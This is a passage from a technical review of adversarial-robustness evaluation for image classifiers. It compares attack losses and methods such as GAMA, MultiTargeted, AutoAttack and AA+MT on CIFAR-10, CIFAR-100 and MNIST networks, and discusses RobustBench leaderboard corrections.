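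*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the idea with a larger study, which attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10-step and 200-step PGD. One of them, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the short attack and 8.4% under the long one. For each image, the study measured "drift", which is how much further iterative PGD lowers the margin than a single step does, relative to the fall that a linear approximation predicts. Drift is zero on a linear model, because a single full step is already optimal there (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Drift under the short attack predicted which networks would collapse under the long one, with a rank correlation of 0.81, while accuracy under the short attack did not (−0.006). Departures from linearity therefore go with a need for more search. However, the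 extra search in this study came from more steps instead of more restarts, and the study did not compare MultiTargeted with the margin loss.

### GAMA: a guided start

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, published in 2020, tried to get the benefit of per-class attacks from a single run. Their attack, GAMA, maximises

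$$-p_y(\xi) + \max_{j \neq y} p_j(\xi) + \lambda\,\lVert p(\xi) - p(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and λ falls to zero during the run. The first two terms are the margin in probabilities. The last term rewards any move away from the original output, and its gradient weights each class by how far that class's probability has already moved. If one wrong class has risen by nine percentage points and another by one, the first gets nine times the weight. Early steps therefore build on whichever class is already giving way, and once λ reaches zero the attack pursues the margin alone.

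The paper compares GAMA with MultiTargeted on ten CIFAR-10 networks. MultiTargeted attacked the five leading wrong classes for 100 steps each, and GAMA ran five restarts of 100 steps. MultiTargeted gave the lower accuracy on five networks, GAMA on four, and they tied on one. No gap exceeded 0.21 points. Both were much stronger than five restarts of APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.0 points more than APGD did on each of the ten networks.

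GAMA-MT combines the two ideas by running the guided attack once for each of the five leading classes. It gave the lowest accuracy on all ten networks, 0.14 to 0.35 points below MultiTargeted. With 100-step runs and 20 restarts, it took first place on the TRADES leaderboard at 53.01%. That is four images below the combined result of the three DeepMind attacks, so those attacks had missed some adversarial examples, though very few.

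### Changing the loss during a run

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, split a single 100-step run into stages with different losses, each starting from the image the previous stage reached. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss beat every single-loss run on all 25 networks they tested. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, presumably because the two are so similar. The three-stage version beat a single run of GAMA on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks and tied on two.

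They tested an attack modelled on MultiTargeted, but not MultiTargeted itself. The attack makes two separate runs from the original image, one with 50 steps on cross-entropy and one with 50 on the margin, and succeeds if either run does. Alternation beat it on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.11 to 0.46 points. This is weak evidence about MultiTargeted, because neither run had a fixed target class.

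Antoniou and colleagues also suggest that GAMA may succeed because its loss changes as λ falls, not because of the smoothing its designers intended. They say this needs more experiments.

### A loss designed around floating-point error

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) attributes the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point error. Cross-entropy uses exponentials of logit differences. In single precision, these round to zero when the true class's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 103, and the gradient vanishes. To prevent this, Yu and Xu divide all the logits by the gap between the two highest before computing cross-entropy, and treat that gap as a constant when differentiating.

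The effect is large on one CIFAR-10 network whose top two logits differ by thousands. Its measured accuracy was 79.12% when the attack used cross-entropy, 40.07% with the margin loss and 40.06% with the rescaled loss. With GAMA, which works with probabilities, it was 79.69%. MultiTargeted's logit difference contains no exponentials, so this failure cannot affect it.

Most networks have much smaller gaps, between about 2 and 10 for the TRADES network, and Yu and Xu blame rounding error there. But when they raised the precision from 16 to 64 bits, the accuracy measured by ordinary PGD hardly changed, which casts doubt on this explanation. A likelier explanation is that rescaling spreads the gradient over more classes. Suppose the true class leads one wrong class by 8 and another by 10. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the nearer class about 7.4 times the weight of the other, and dividing the logits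 by 8 reduces that ratio to about 1.3. Yu and Xu also found that attacks using more of the logits broke more images, which fits this explanation.

They plot per-class versions of several losses on the TRADES network but print no figures for them. All the papers did attack that network at ε = 0.031, so their results can stand side by side:

| Attack on the TRADES network | Maximum steps per image | Accuracy | Source |
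|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PGD | 180,000 | 53.70% | Gowal and colleagues |
| MultiTargeted, all nine classes | 180,000 | 53.07% | Gowal and colleagues |
| MultiTargeted, top five | 500 | 53.32% | Sriramanan and colleagues |
| GAMA, one run | 100 | 53.29% | Sriramanan and colleagues |
| GAMA-MT, top five | 500 | 53.09% | Sriramanan and colleagues |
| Alternating losses | 100 | 53.41% | Antoniou and colleagues |
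| Rescaled cross-entropy | 100 | 53.22% | Yu and Xu |

Yu and Xu measured 53.38% for a single run of GAMA, so differences of a tenth of a point between papers mean little, but larger ones are informative. Every later loss did better in 100 steps than tuned PGD did in 180,000. With 500 steps, MultiTargeted came within a quarter of a point of its 2019 result, so most of the steps behind that result added very little.

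### Tests of losses in 2025 and 2026

Cross-entropy still fails in current work. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that APGD with cross-entropy did not bring one classifier to 0% accuracy at ε = 255/255, even after extensive tuning. An attack with that ε can turn any image into any other. The paper then switches to a "modified DLR" loss, whose printed formula is the margin loss.

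In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) revised the 2023 rescaled loss, which always scales the top gap to 1, a value chosen by experiment. They replaced that value with one derived from a bound on the gradient's relative error. They report that the new loss beats cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the 2023 loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

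The broadest recent comparison is in *MOS-Attack* by Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), who ran 50-step APGD with eight losses on 17 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Four of the losses came from earlier automated searches, and most of these were built from nested softmax functions. One of these four was the strongest single loss on every network, ahead of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR.

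Guo and colleagues' attack optimises several losses together over a small set of perturbed images. One large CIFAR-10 network misclassified 33.51% of images when the attack used three of the losses found by search, and 31.19% when it used cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Guo and colleagues cite MultiTargeted as an early attack with several losses but did not run it, so their results don't show whether a separate run for each class would still strengthen an attack that uses the searched losses.

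## AutoAttack and DeepMind's combined evaluations from 2020

DeepMind's 2019 tests of regular PGD needed a grid search for every network. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted to remove such tuning, which they considered a frequent cause of inflated robustness figures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network and dataset. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it.

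### The four attacks

Two of the attacks use APGD, for which the tester sets only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which gives the attack more time to explore with large steps early on.

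Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε did best because it amounts to a kind of random search.

They also introduced the DLR loss. Write $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th highest logit. Then

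$$\hat L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin loss. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5. The margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/5, or −0.4. A defence can multiply every logit by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The margin loss then becomes −2,000, but the DLR loss is still −0.4 because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

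Cross-entropy is sensitive to the scale of the logits. On one CIFAR-10 network where its gradient had vanished, Croce and Hein made PGD work again by dividing the logits by a constant. The margin loss and MultiTargeted's logit difference are much less sensitive, because rescaling only multiplies their gradients by a constant, which the sign function removes completely and Adam almost completely. Extreme rescaling could still cause numerical problems in principle. In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

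| Part of AutoAttack | What it searches for | Most computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | any wrong answer | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | any wrong answer, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one other. Square Attack needs only the network's output scores. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. Croce and Hein included it because some defences defeat every attack that relies on gradients.

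For a target class $t$, the numerator of the DLR loss becomes $z_t - z_y$, the logit difference that MultiTargeted uses. The denominator changes from $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$ to $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$, because with the original denominator the loss would be constant at −1, with zero gradient, whenever the true class ranked first and the target third.

AutoAttack's targeted runs use the same idea as MultiTargeted. On ten-class data, both attacks target every wrong class. With more classes, AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, much like MultiTargeted's option of attacking only the leading classes. This resemblance is not evidence that one attack came from the other, because Croce and Hein do not cite the MultiTargeted paper, and Carlini and colleagues had already recommended in February 2019 that attacks target each wrong class in turn.

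### Targeted against untargeted runs

Croce and Hein also tested whether targeting specific classes strengthens the attack. They ran APGD on the untargeted DLR loss with five restarts, and on the targeted loss with one run for each of nine classes. Outside MNIST, the targeted runs gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The gap was 1.75 points on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network (46.03% untargeted, 44.28% targeted) and reached 12.48 points on another network. The exception was a defence that makes the classifier's output discontinuous.

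On MNIST, the untargeted runs were stronger on six of nine networks, the targeted runs were stronger on two, and the two tied on one. This fits DeepMind's 2019 explanation of its own MNIST results, which was based on local linearity.

In this comparison, the targeted attack had 900 steps and the untargeted one 500, but the extra steps probably don't explain much of the result. When Sriramanan and colleagues gave MultiTargeted and untargeted APGD five runs each, MultiTargeted was still stronger on all ten of their CIFAR-10 networks.

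### Strength and cost

AutoAttack and MultiTargeted give almost the same figures on the CIFAR-10 networks from the public leaderboards. Croce and Hein attacked publicly released weights, apparently the same ones that Gowal and colleagues attacked in 2019. The 2019 figures below are for PGD+MT, which adds runs on the margin loss to MultiTargeted.

| Network | PGD+MT, 2019 | AutoAttack | Targeted APGD alone |
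|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 44.03% | 44.04% | 44.28% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 53.07% | 53.08% | 53.10% |
| MadryLab, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 88.36% | 88.50% | 90.57% |

On each CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks' results differ by one image in 10,000, but MultiTargeted was allowed far more computation. Its leaderboard runs allowed 180,000 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10 (PGD+MT slightly more), while AutoAttack allows 1,900 steps and 5,000 queries. A query needs only a forward pass, while a gradient step also needs a backward pass, so MultiTargeted's compute limit was very roughly 40 to 50 times higher. Both attacks stop working on an image once they have broken it, so only the images they fail to break use the full limit.

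These figures overstate the computation MultiTargeted needs. Most of its 180,000 steps added little, and on the TRADES network AutoAttack's targeted APGD came within three images of MultiTargeted's result in 900 steps. The gain in efficiency therefore came mostly from avoiding unnecessary steps, and targeted APGD kept MultiTargeted's choice of one run per class.

On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, alone reduced the robust accuracy of MadryLab's network to 88.56% with 5,000 queries. PGD+MT broke only 20 more images, even though it was allowed more than 1.8 million gradient steps per image.

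AutoAttack's main effect was to show that published robustness claims were often too high. Croce and Hein used it to re-test 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

Two networks from papers that Kohli had co-written hardly moved:

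| Paper | Published | AutoAttack | Targeted APGD | Untargeted APGD on DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin and colleagues, 2019) | 52.81% | 52.84% | 52.85% | 55.46% |
| *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) | 56.30% | 56.03% | 56.27% | 62.03% |

The network from Qin and colleagues is the only one of the 49 for which AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy than the published one. Croce and Hein describe the original test as a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. MultiTargeted used 180 runs per image on CIFAR-10 in 2019, so the variant may well have been MultiTargeted. For both papers, the published accuracies are within 0.04 points of those from AutoAttack's targeted runs, and 2.7 and 5.7 points below those from its untargeted runs. This suggests, though only indirectly,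 that both teams attacked one class at a time.

### AA+MT

DeepMind's team went on using MultiTargeted after AutoAttack appeared, but combined the two. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to find out which ingredients of adversarial training improve robustness. They tested them with a sequence of three attacks, which they called AA+MT:

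1. APGD on cross-entropy, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
2. APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
3. MultiTargeted, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The sequence leaves out FAB and Square Attack and uses MultiTargeted in place of AutoAttack's targeted runs. When tested on two networks from other groups, the sequence found adversarial examples for four more images than AutoAttack on one network and six more on the other.

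Testing with AA+MT mattered most for MART, a training method that treats correctly and incorrectly classified training images differently. One large MART network kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under AA+MT. The best network in the study kept 65.87% under AA+MT, so anyone who relied on 20-step PGD could have thought the MART network had set a record. Gowal and colleagues concluded that MART tends to produce a moderate form of gradient masking.

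DeepMind's researchers found more gradient masking when they changed the loss used by the attack during training. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data. The weaker test is 40-step PGD on the margin loss.

| Training method | Loss of the training attack | 40-step PGD | AA+MT | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
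| Standard adversarial training | margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| TRADES | margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

Standard training with the margin loss ranks first of the four under PGD but last under AA+MT. With extra unlabelled images, its drop between the two tests grew to 6.35 points. The PGD test used the same loss as the training attack, so the network may have learned to resist that particular search. A good loss for testing a network is therefore not necessarily a good one for training it. However, the experiment used a single margin attack per image, so it doesn't show whether BETA, which trains on the best of several per-class attacks, has the same problem.

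The team then combined the most useful techniques: TRADES, larger networks, a smoother activation function and weight averaging during training. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained with extra data reached 65.88% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for the previous record. Without extra data, the record rose from 53.74% to 57.20%. These gains are far larger than any difference between the two tests' results on CIFAR-10.

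| Data and threat model | Extra data | AA+MT | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | no | 57.14% | 57.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | yes | 65.87% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 128/255 | no | 74.45% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 128/255 | yes | 80.45% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | no | 30.67% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | yes | 37.70% | 36.88% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | no | 96.38% | 96.34% |

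The ℓ2 threat model limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. AA+MT is slightly stronger on CIFAR-10, but full AutoAttack is stronger on CIFAR-100, by 0.64 and 0.82 points.

FAB and Square Attack are unlikely to be the reason, since targeted APGD alone came within 0.06 points of the full ensemble on the two CIFAR-100 networks that Croce and Hein tested. A likelier cause is that AA+MT spread its ten restarts over 99 wrong classes. AutoAttack concentrates on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, where Gao and colleagues found nearly all the successful attacks on CIFAR-100.

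### RobustBench

AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench's public leaderboard. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues say they chose it because it needs no tuning and had lowered the published robust accuracy of almost every network. They promised to replace it if another attack without free parameters consistently did better with similar computation. They also accept results from other attacks, and cite DeepMind's combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted as an example. The leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found.

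AutoAttack was still the standard on 2 April 2026, when RobustBench listed twelve CIFAR-10 networks from three DeepMind papers: the 2020 study, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). For eleven of them, DeepMind's evaluation with MultiTargeted gives the lowest known accuracy, between 0.01 and 0.13 points below AutoAttack's figure. The average difference is under 0.05 points, or about five images. The ranking changes in one place, where a DeepMind network falls from 62.80% under AutoAttack to 62.76%, behind a rival with 62.79%.

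A group outside DeepMind found equally small differences. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tested their own training method, OA-AT, and an earlier one, AWP, with both attacks:

| Network | AutoAttack | MultiTargeted | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, CIFAR-10 | 56.17% | 56.17% | 56.15% |
| OA-AT, CIFAR-10 | 58.04% | 58.06% | 58.03% |
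| AWP, CIFAR-100 | 29.92% | 29.92% | 29.91% |
| OA-AT, CIFAR-100 | 30.35% | 30.49% | 30.34% |

Adding MultiTargeted to full AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points, and Addepalli and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack was sufficient. MultiTargeted alone was almost as strong as AutoAttack, including on CIFAR-100, which supports the view that AA+MT's weaker results on that dataset came from its settings.

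The same paper shows that the type of attack can matter much more than the amount of computation. On a smaller OA-AT network, 1,000 restarts of 50-step PGD reduced accuracy to 55.37%. AutoAttack reduced it to 50.88%, and GAMA-MT, which also runs separately for each target class, reduced it to 50.90%.

### Attacks adapted to one defence

The large corrections on RobustBench come from evaluations that testers designed for a particular defence.

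| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack and images made by attacking the underlying network |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with approximate gradients |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2024 network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with approximate gradients |
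| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | an adaptive version of AutoAttack |

The k-winners-take-all defence makes the classifier discontinuous, so gradients are a poor guide for attacks. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by over 10 points more than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks did, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it much further. In response, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack warn the tester when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve.

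The neural ODE defence adds a block to one of DeepMind's 2021 networks, which has a robust accuracy of 66.56% on its own. Under AutoAttack, the block seemed to raise this to 71.28%. Testers then attacked the original DeepMind network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. Together with AutoAttack, these images reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, so the block had made attacks harder to find without making the network more robust than the original. With the corrected figure, the defence ranked sixteenth instead of fourth.

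MeanSparse inserts an operation that simplifies a trained network's internal features. Testers obtained the lower figures by replacing this operation with a smoother approximation when they computed gradients. Without that correction, MeanSparse would rank first on the leaderboard instead of second.

In most of these cases the problem was the gradients, or the network the attack used to compute them. MultiTargeted changes only the loss, so it would probably have missed many of the same adversarial examples. RobustBench tries to limit the problem by excluding networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

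Mathematical proofs guarantee a minimum robust accuracy for two networks, both trained with a 2020 method that makes networks easy to verify. AutoAttack left the MNIST network with 93.96% accuracy, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the figures are 32.64% and 32.24%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points on MNIST and 0.40 points on CIFAR-10. Such tight bounds are not available for the networks at the top of the leaderboard, whose designers trained them for high accuracy under attack rather than ease of verification.
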